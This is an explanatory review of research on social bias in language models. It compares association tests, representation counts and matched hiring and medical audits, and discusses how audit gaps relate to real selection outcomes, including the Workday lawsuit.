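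In the table, a positive number means a higher result for elite surnames than for common ones. The last column gives the result of an equivalence test with a prespecified margin of 0.10 standard deviations.

| Model | Association gap (points of 100) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Decision gap shown to be within ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
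| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common surnames. All eight associated elite surnames with higher status than rare surnames, so rarity can't explain the associations.

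Five models passed the equivalence test. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass, though neither showed a detectable preference for elite surnames. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap in favour of elite surnames, which was barely significant before any correction for testing eight models (p = 0.04). It also had one of the weakest associations.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.20. With so few models, this figure is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval is to transform the correlation *r* into

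z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here *z* is 0.204 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95 percent interval for *z* runs from −0.67 to 1.08. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. At the upper end, association scores would account for more than 60 percent of the variation in decision gaps between models. At the lower end, models with stronger associations would tend to favour elite surnames less. The data are compatible with either.

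The correlation also depends on the units. The study calculated it from raw score differences, although the spread of scores differed greatly between models. Using the standardized gaps in the table instead gives a correlation of −0.19. This shows that eight models are too few to establish much, not that the true relationship is negative.

The study also matched elite surnames with common ones and compared the gaps for each pair within each model. Across the 80 combinations, the correlation was 0.065. If the results were independent, the interval would be −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relationship. But the same names and models recur, so the results aren't fully independent and the real interval is probably wider.

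The results for individual models are more informative than either correlation because they show that a strong association can exist alongside nearly equal treatment. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones, but the gap in its decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Claude's results were similar.

In another version of the study's association test, models could answer that a surname was not enough to judge by. GPT-5.4 Mini always gave that answer, while Gemini always inferred status from elite surnames and never from the others. Neither model had a detectable decision gap, so a model's willingness to state a stereotype was no better at predicting one.

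However, the decision task made surnames easy to ignore. The correlation with the formula's ranking of the applications was 0.996 for Gemini and 0.988 for Claude, so surnames could have had almost no effect. The study still found no reliable gap when the instructions omitted the formula's weights, but the applications contained the same detailed evidence. Names might matter more when applications contain little information and instructions are vague, as in An and colleagues' audit, where models wrote emails to applicants they knew little about. The study's plan also included repeating some of the requests and trying a different language, but both were skipped after the study went over a spending limit.

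### Associations that did track choices

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a clear relationship between GPT-4's associations and its decisions. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair groups with ideas. Their version gives a model a list of words about home and work and tells it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

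The score is the share of home words the model pairs with Julia, plus the share of work words it pairs with Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven home words and Ben gets six of seven work words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A perfectly stereotyped list scores 1, and a list with no overall lean scores 0.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models' word lists were biased for 19 of the 21. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it chose neither 98 percent of the time. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same word test on models that reason before answering and found that reasoning reduces some of the bias.

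For the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each one of two roles. In one case, Julia and Ben are a married couple running two workshops, and the model chooses who leads the one on weddings and who leads the one on management. The decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists were.

To test whether the two results were related, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. A one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, with an interval from about 2.1 to 3.4. If the odds were even at a score of 0, GPT-4 would make a stereotyped decision 73 percent of the time at a score of 1.

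This is a strong relationship, but the design may have helped produce it. GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it made the decision, and a language model's output depends on all the preceding text, so a list that paired Julia with weddings could have made the matching decision more likely. The researchers combined the tasks so that they could compare each list with the decision that followed it. An auditor who wants to predict decisions in a working system would need to measure the associations in a separate session.

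The decisions also reused the ideas from the word lists. The prompt required the two people to lead different workshops, which left no obvious way to treat them alike. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles itself rather than working from a fixed base profile, so a stereotype could have affected the descriptions before the model assigned any roles.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the association test, which may make the task less like real decisions. They also take the result to suggest that a bias test predicts decisions better when it resembles them more closely. That is plausible, but an auditor who needs a test that similar to the decision could just as well test the decision directly.

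### Do the choice tasks explain the difference?

The Chilean study had models score one application at a time, while Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two people. A forced choice can magnify a slight preference, so this difference in format is an obvious explanation for the different results.

Bai and colleagues provide some evidence for it. When they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person, its answers were less biased. It agreed that female students should study science 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the humanities. But some bias remained. GPT-4's average rate of agreement to unfavourable assignments was 0.85 for people from marginalized groups and 0.59 for others. For favourable assignments, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.97 and 0.93.

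So format is probably only part of the explanation. The Chilean applications contained far more relevant evidence, and the models were two or three years newer. Also, Bai and colleagues compared word lists and decisions from one model, prompt by prompt, while the Chilean study compared models and pairs of surnames. A model could make more stereotyped decisions after producing more stereotyped lists, even if models with higher average scores didn't make more biased decisions.

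A researcher could separate these explanations by testing the same names on the same models in both formats, with and without detailed qualifications, and measuring the associations in separate sessions.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that associations could affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) compared three small models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, on sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The average difference gave a direction in each model's activations that roughly corresponds to expertise.

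When they then added users' demographic details to questions about work, the details changed how far the model's activity pointed in the expertise direction, even when the reading level of its answers hardly changed with race or gender. The smaller of two Gemma models gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the pattern wasn't a simple preference for dominant groups.

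Artificially pushing the models' activity away from expertise during a hiring task cut the share of applicants accepted from 50 to 25 percent in the smaller Gemma model and from 95 to 41 percent in Llama 3 8B. This shows that a model's internal estimate of competence can affect its hiring decisions. But a name or a stated race may not change that estimate enough to alter many decisions, since the artificial push could be much larger than any change that comes from demographic details.

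### GPT-4's invented patients and its treatment advice

There is less evidence on whether counts predict decisions, and the most useful studies measure both in the same model. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) did this for medicine in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They had GPT-4 invent 1,000 patients with each of 18 conditions, using ten different prompts, and compared the patients with published figures on who has each condition in the United States. Those figures are a sensible reference distribution for teaching cases, which should help students learn who gets a disease.

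The counts were skewed. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 exaggerated both patterns. Of the 1,000 patients it invented with the disease, 966 were Black and 835 were women. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect men and women at similar rates, but GPT-4 wrote about men much more often. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, except among patients with hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

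The researchers then ran matched audits on 19 teaching cases written by experts. They changed only the patient's race and gender, and asked GPT-4 for likely diagnoses, further tests and treatment. In seven of the 19 cases, race or gender significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. It recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, 9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important 71 percent of the time for men and 58 percent for women.

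Both measures showed that GPT-4 was biased, but the counts did not reliably predict who would be worse off. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients among the patients it invented for many conditions, yet it recommended fewer scans for them. In a case of sore throat, it ranked HIV and syphilis higher for Asian and Hispanic men than for White men. Both diseases were among the 18 conditions, but an auditor would not expect this ranking from the fact that GPT-4 generally invented too few Asian and Hispanic patients. No group fared worst in every case, and GPT-4 agreed most strongly that a patient was exaggerating pain when the patient was a White man.

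Zack and colleagues didn't test whether a skewed count for an illness predicts errors in diagnosing that illness. The seven cases where the ranking changed involved illnesses, such as migraine and heart failure, that weren't among the 18 conditions. The researchers found that GPT-4 was not consistently better at recognizing a disease in groups where it is more common, which suggests that its diagnoses didn't simply follow prevalence.

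The measures can diverge partly because they involve different probabilities. The share of a model's invented patients who belong to a group reflects the probability that someone with a disease belongs to that group. A diagnosis depends on the probability that a group member with certain symptoms has the disease. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a population and 50 percent of the people with some disease. Its members are then nine times as likely as other people to have it, because (50/10) / (50/90) = 9. If 97 percent of a model's invented patients with the disease belong to the group, and the model used that share in its diagnoses, it would treat members as about 290 times as likely as other people to have it. The differences Zack and colleagues found in diagnoses were much smaller. In the two cases they examined most closely, the diagnoses that shifted significantly by gender moved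 by an average of about half a place in one case and just over one place in the other, on a list of ten.

A model asked for an example may simply produce the most typical patient every time. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) found some support for this by repeating the count with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. They read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 patients and saw it choose demographic details because a condition was "more prevalent in" some group, without accounting for how much more prevalent it was.

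The reasoning models' counts were no better than GPT-4's. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study, which used slightly different prompts. The new prompts always specified the United States, which should have brought the counts closer to American figures if it had any effect.

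Docking and colleagues didn't test treatment decisions, and they call for research on whether the skew affects them. Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment found almost no differences by race or sex in newer models. A medical model may therefore represent patients unevenly and still treat them nearly equally, but these two studies can't establish this because they examined different medical problems and neither used both measures.

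### Résumés that a model writes and scores

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same 32 names to test how GPT-3.5 scores résumés and how it writes them. For the scoring, the researchers put each name on ten real résumés, one per occupation. Three separate prompts asked for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring, each from 1 to 100. They repeated every request 50 times.

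The differences were small and depended on the prompt. On the overall rating, White names scored 1.1 points higher than Asian names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 0.8 higher than Hispanic names. On the interview question, women scored 0.3 points lower than men, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the hiring question, there was no significant overall difference by race or gender.

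The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write ten résumés for each name, giving it only the name. Because the researchers chose the names, this measures how the model portrays people rather than which people appear. On average, the résumés for women had 16 fewer months of work experience, and those for Asian names had 18 fewer. Fifteen of the 80 résumés with Asian names and three of the 80 with Hispanic names listed education and work abroad. None of the résumés with White or Black names did, and none with Black names listed work in engineering.

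The two measures partly agreed. GPT-3.5 gave women less experience in the résumés it wrote, and it tended to score them slightly lower on two of the three prompts. It also gave most engineering and computing jobs to men and tended to score women lower in majority-male occupations. But the portrayals don't explain why the racial gap appeared on only one prompt. Résumés for Black names didn't have significantly less experience, although Black names got lower overall ratings.

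Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the written résumés revealed latent biases in the model. That may be right, but hiring audits of GPT-3.5 by Gaebler and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues found gaps in opposite directions. One set of portrayals can't predict both results, unless updates to the model explain the difference.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write résumés and then score them. They gave it 16 women's names and 16 men's names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, and had it write 20 résumés per name for each of 54 occupations. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

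The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher than younger ones. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The model had portrayed men as more experienced, so its scores matched that portrayal for older applicants but not for younger ones.

The indirect effect of making women younger appears to be tiny. After adjustment for occupation and name, each additional year of age raised the score by about 0.04 points out of 100, so making women 1.6 years younger would lower their average score by about 0.06 points. The difference in how age affects men's and women's scores could matter more. Each year raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, so between the ages of 30 and 60 the gap would shift in men's favour by about 1.2 points.

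These results can't show how much the name itself affected the score, because the résumés also differed in content. An older man's résumé may have scored higher because of that content. In Gao and colleagues' matched audit, which used identical profiles, the same model advanced women slightly more often than men. Although the model wrote women as less experienced, it did not penalize them when the file stated their experience.

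But if an applicant uses the model to draft her résumé and accepts its portrayal of her career, that portrayal can become part of the evidence used to screen her. She could then score lower even if the screening system ignores names.

A skewed portrayal can also affect decisions by influencing people. In another part of the study, Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search for pictures on Google. People who found a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed that its workers were 5.5 years younger on average than people who found a picture of a man did. The experiment used images rather than text from a language model, but it shows one way representation could matter even if a model's own decisions are fair.

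DeepSeek V3.1 was in both van der Linden and colleagues' count of workers and Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. In a typical occupation, all the workers in its count were the same gender, but its gender gap in hiring was only about two points. Black workers were underrepresented on average across the four models in the count, but DeepSeek advanced applicants with Black names slightly more often than those with White names.

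## Whether an audit gap predicts unequal outcomes in use

A matched audit measures how a model responds to test files. A gap in those responses harms a real applicant only if it changes who gets selected and the employer acts on that selection. A hiring process can also reject far more women than men even when its model has no audit gap.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

Audits usually report the average difference in scores or in the share of "yes" answers. But an employer with four interview slots takes the four applicants with the highest scores, so a name that changes only scores far below the cutoff does not affect who gets an interview.

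Suppose a model scores the same five résumés under names from two groups, A and B. With the A names, four résumés get 80 and the fifth gets 30. With the B names, all five get 70. Both groups average 70, so the audit gap is zero. But if the four highest-scoring of the ten applications get interviews, all four interviews go to applicants with A names.

Cyberey and colleagues tested how well the average score gap tracks who gets selected in ten open models, all from 2024 or earlier and most of them small. For résumé screening, they had GPT-3.5 write six résumés of varying strength for each of four jobs, then added names that suggested one of four races and one of two genders. Each simulated pool held one candidate from each of the eight groups, and they selected the candidates with the highest probability of a "yes". In a second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by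 learners from ten places in Asia, and the researchers selected the essays with the highest grades.

The researchers compared each group's selection rate with that of White men or native speakers, then correlated the differences with two measures of bias.

| Measure | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
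| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The rank-biserial correlation does not depend on the size of score differences. Each candidate in one group is compared with each candidate in the other, and the correlation is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate ranks higher minus the share in which the second group's does. In the example with five résumés, the A name ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the B name in 5, so the correlation is (20 − 5)/25, or 0.6.

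The results probably differed between tasks because the scores were distributed differently. Most résumés scored high and a few scored extremely low, and those few could move a group's average without affecting who won a place. The essay scores were more balanced. The correlation for résumés stayed weak, between 0.13 and 0.19, as the number of places rose from one to five. The average score gap also often made models with larger selection gaps look fairer than models with smaller ones, and it understated how much White women lost.

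The rank measure and the simulated selections were bound to agree closely (0.86) because Cyberey and colleagues calculated both from the same scores. The result shows that averaging can discard the information that determines who gets a place, but it doesn't show that a rank measure predicts whom an employer will hire.

Rank measures can also raise false alarms. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description. They used five jobs and 100 invented candidates, and added cues such as gender, age or disability to the résumés. The changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but two measures based on the rankings gave borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral résumés,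 which had no demographic cue, so bias can't explain it. Changes in rank also don't always affect the shortlist, since a candidate who drops from 40th to 45th place would miss a ten-name shortlist either way.

An auditor can avoid choosing between these measures by measuring selection directly. The auditor takes a real pool of applicants, changes the name on one application, leaves the others unchanged, and checks whether that applicant gains or loses a place on the shortlist at the employer's actual quota. Repeating this for every applicant and averaging the results gives an audit gap in places won or lost.

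### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Economists had already raised a related objection to audits of employers. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) warned that audits can find discrimination where none exists and miss it where it does. Part of the argument, which he and Siegelman developed in 1993, concerns what employers assume about things a résumé leaves out.

Suppose an employer believes that two groups are equally good on average in these unseen qualities, but that the qualities vary more in one group. An applicant whose résumé falls well short of the job's standard would be good enough only with exceptional unseen qualities, which are more common in the more varied group. An applicant whose résumé comfortably exceeds the standard would fail only with very poor unseen qualities, which are also more common in that group.

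Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, puts this into a formula. In simplified form,

callback rate = Φ[(q − c) / s]

where *q* is the quality the résumé shows, *c* is the employer's cutoff and *s* is the perceived spread (standard deviation) of the unseen qualities. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table uses a spread of 1 for one group and 1.2 for the other, with no penalty against either.

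| Quality shown on the résumé | Callback rate, spread of 1 | Callback rate, spread of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the cutoff | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| At the cutoff | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One unit above the cutoff | 84.1% | 79.8% |

An audit would find a gap of about four points in favour of the more varied group if it used only the weak résumé, and a gap of about the same size against that group if it used only the strong one.

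Neumark regards a gap of this kind as an artefact of the study, because researchers send résumés of similar quality while real applicants vary widely. If half of the real applicants in the example were one unit below the cutoff and half were one unit above, the employer would call back 50 percent of each group. But if 90 percent were below the cutoff, as they might be for a sought-after job, the callback rates would be 22.7 and 26.2 percent. The groups would then have unequal outcomes even though the employer rated neither lower on average.

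The same arithmetic applies to a language model whenever its scores for one group's versions vary more than another's around the same average, whatever the reason. Auditors of models have two advantages over researchers who write to employers. They can measure the spread directly if the model gives scores, and they can use an employer's past applications as base profiles. Neumark points out that researchers who write to employers can't tell what the population of applicants looks like.

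For yes-or-no answers, Neumark offers a correction that needs résumés of different strengths. A better résumé helps a group less when the spread of its unseen qualities is wider. In the table, moving from the weak résumé to the strong one shifts the first group by 2 units on the scale inside Φ and the second group by 1.67, so the second group's spread is 2/1.67 = 1.2 times the first's. The gap that remains after adjusting for this ratio is the penalty against one group, which is zero in this example.

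The correction assumes that the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution and that employers value each qualification equally in both groups. The second assumption could easily fail, for example if an employer distrusts degrees only when Black applicants hold them. A researcher can partly test it with several qualifications, because each should give about the same ratio.

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which stronger résumés had raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. In the main analyses, the estimated spread was 15 to 37 percent larger for Black names, but the difference was never statistically significant. The adjustment raised the estimated penalty for a Black name from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. The original study may therefore have understated discrimination,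 but the new margins of error were about six times as wide, and three of the four main estimates were compatible with no penalty.

The correction had a different effect on some other studies. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten experiments they could find with suitable data. The estimates for housing were robust to it, but just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction makes estimates less precise, which weakens this result as evidence against discrimination.

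Heckman also objected that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm, where a member of the affected group ends up. Workers who expect bad treatment at some companies can apply elsewhere. Similarly, the discrimination applicants face from language models depends on which models employers use and whether applicants can avoid them, which is hard if many employers buy the same software. An average over the fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' audit doesn't account for either factor.

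### What a name swap leaves unchanged

Suppose a screening model never sees names, so a matched audit of names would find no gap. The model selects 40 percent of applicants with an unbroken career and 10 percent of those who took a year or more out of work. If 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have such a break, the model selects 28 percent of the women and 37 percent of the men. The impact ratio is 28/37, or 0.76, which is below the 80 percent warning line.

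Real applications contain many details like the career break, which may be one reason removing names hardly changed the impact ratios in Gaebler and colleagues' teaching study.

A low impact ratio doesn't show which résumé detail caused it or whether the employer has a good reason to use that detail. A matched audit can help identify the detail if the auditor varies the résumé's content instead of the name. Adding a career break to one of two otherwise identical résumés would measure the penalty for the break, and the employer's records would show how many men and women the penalty affects. The employer would still have to defend the penalty as relevant to the job.

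The same gap between two groups gives a lower ratio when selection rates are lower. If an employer selects 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of another, the gap is 2 points and the ratio is 0.96. If it selects 5 percent and 3 percent, the gap is still 2 points but the ratio is 0.60. In Gao and colleagues' race comparison, the widest gap was 3 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. That model advanced 42 percent of applicants, so the ratio was about 0.93. The same gap would be a serious disparity in a much more selective process.

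New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by race and gender, and it requires the ratios to be published. It doesn't require matched audits. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity. Employers also decide whether the law covers their software, and researchers found only nineteen published audits from the law's first six months.

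For software that produces scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could publish equal rates at the median and still have a very uneven shortlist. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.2, the two groups pass at equal rates when the cutoff is in the middle and at different rates when it is towards the extremes.

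### The dispute over Workday's software

The lawsuit against Workday depends on many of the same steps between a model's output and an applicant's rejection. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday had to face the claims, and the parties moved on to whether applicants can sue as a group.

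Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. One opposes the proposed nationwide classes, which allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability and which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have already joined the age claim. The judge had provisionally approved that group in May 2025. A hearing on both filings is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments.

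Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. The case concerns three features, which match résumés to job postings, measure how well applications fit, and alert recruiters to past applicants. Workday says that two companies built these features, that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters then decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000.

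If the features do vary this much between customers, an audit of one configuration can't represent them all. An auditor would have to test each employer's settings, or at least a random sample. Even then, the audit would show only what the software did with a file, and the plaintiffs would still need evidence of what recruiters did next.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected many times, so their experiences would look similar at both sets of employers even if the software lowered some applicants' chances. A better comparison would include all applicants at each employer and test whether the difference in selection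 rates between groups changed when the employer switched a feature on.

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' evidence also has gaps. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.

### Recruiters and the recommendations they see

Workday's defence depends partly on how independently recruiters decide. Cyberey and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and made racial disparities worse.

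In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased AI recommendations affect hiring choices. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured no race, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group, in up to 90 percent of cases. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made people 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status.

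The experiment is good evidence that a human reviewer cannot be relied on to correct a biased model's recommendations. It is weaker evidence about the gaps of a point or two that recent audits have found, because the simulated systems could have much stronger preferences. But a reviewer who follows obviously lopsided recommendations is unlikely to correct a bias too slight to notice in a few dozen files.

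A simple formula shows how the model's gap and the reviewer's own can combine. If a reviewer adopts the model's recommendation in a share *r* of cases and decides independently in the rest, then

gap in outcomes = r × (model's gap) + (1 − r) × (reviewer's gap)

Suppose the model favours Black applicants by 1 point and the reviewer, working alone, favours White applicants by 2. If the reviewer follows the model 80 percent of the time, the outcome favours Black applicants by 0.4 points. If the reviewer follows it 20 percent of the time, the outcome favours White applicants by 1.4 points, the opposite of the direction an audit of the model alone would show.

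The formula assumes that reviewers follow the model equally often for every group. If they overrule favourable recommendations more often when the applicant is Black, outcomes will be unequal even if the model treats all groups the same. The formula also assumes that reviewers see every file. If the software removes low-ranked applicants first, recruiters cannot reconsider them.

None of the four audits that measured gaps in hiring models compared those gaps with records of whom an employer interviewed, hired or rejected, so none can establish how many people a gap of a given size harms. Gao and colleagues invented their applicants. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, but as far as they knew, the school district that received them did not evaluate candidates with algorithms. Cyberey and colleagues simulated the selections, and Wilson, Sim and colleagues simulated the recommendations.

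An employer's logs could allow that comparison if they recorded the model's output, the recruiter's decision and each applicant's group. A researcher could rerun the stored applications with different names to measure the audit gap for the real pool, and compare the model's outputs with the recruiters' decisions to see how often they followed the model. With logs from many employers, the researcher could then test whether employers with larger audit gaps also have larger differences between groups in who gets hired, after allowing for differences in the applicants.

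### Name swaps in real conversations

A chatbot's developer can run a matched audit on real users' requests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They submitted real ChatGPT requests under names that suggested different genders and races, and had a language model compare the responses for harmful stereotypes. Human raters checked a sample of the model's judgements. The study covered six of OpenAI's models and 66 tasks, including writing a story and drafting a résumé.

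The researchers found no overall difference in the quality of the responses. On average across all tasks, fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases showed differences that reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate was higher for open-ended requests such as stories, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, did worst.

This audit used real requests, so it avoids the problem that a model may behave differently on artificial test prompts. A rate below 1 in 1,000 is low for any one conversation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many such responses. The study did not measure what users did with the responses, so it can't show whether anyone accepted a lower salary or took worse advice. It also signalled identity only through names, not other cues such as dialect.

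### When the harm comes from the text itself

Stories can do harm by changing what readers believe or how they see their own prospects. A representation count is closer to that harm than a matched audit, because it measures the pattern that readers encounter.

People who read more of a model's writing see more of the pattern. If 90 percent of the engineers in a model's stories are men, someone who reads three stories with one engineer each has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of seeing only male engineers. With equal shares of men and women, the chance is 12.5 percent. Counts therefore matter most when the same people read a lot of a model's writing or when many people read the same few pieces.

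Experiments with pictures suggest that skewed portrayals can change beliefs. In Guilbeault and colleagues' search experiment, pictures changed people's guesses about workers' ages. Vlasceanu and Amodio (*Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, 2022) showed people image results for unfamiliar occupations, with either mostly men or an even mix of men and women. Those who saw mostly men were more inclined to think of the typical worker as a man and to prefer to hire a man.

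Neither experiment tested text from a language model. Pictures show gender at once, while a reader of a story may pay more attention to the plot, or may treat an engineer in it as one invented person who reveals nothing about the profession. Both experiments also measured people's answers soon after they saw the pictures, so we don't know whether the effect lasts. Neither experiment measured how a model's score on a representation count relates to changes in its users' beliefs, so they can't show how unequal representation has to be before it does harm.

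A researcher could test this by randomly giving readers sets of generated stories in which 50, 70 or 90 percent of the engineers are men. Some weeks later, the readers would estimate the share of women in engineering and choose between applicants with equal records. Comparing the groups would show how much the share of men in the stories affects readers' estimates and choices. To apply the result to a real product, the researcher would also have to weight each prompt by how often people use it, because rarely used prompts affect few readers.

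Even if stories clearly changed readers' beliefs, people could disagree about whether the change was harmful. If one engineer in six is a woman, readers of stories with equal numbers of male and female engineers may overestimate women's share of the profession, but they may also become more willing to hire a woman or to consider the job themselves. Someone who wants fiction to inform readers about the workforce would count the overestimate as harm, while someone who wants it to widen readers' sense of who can do the job would welcome their greater willingness.
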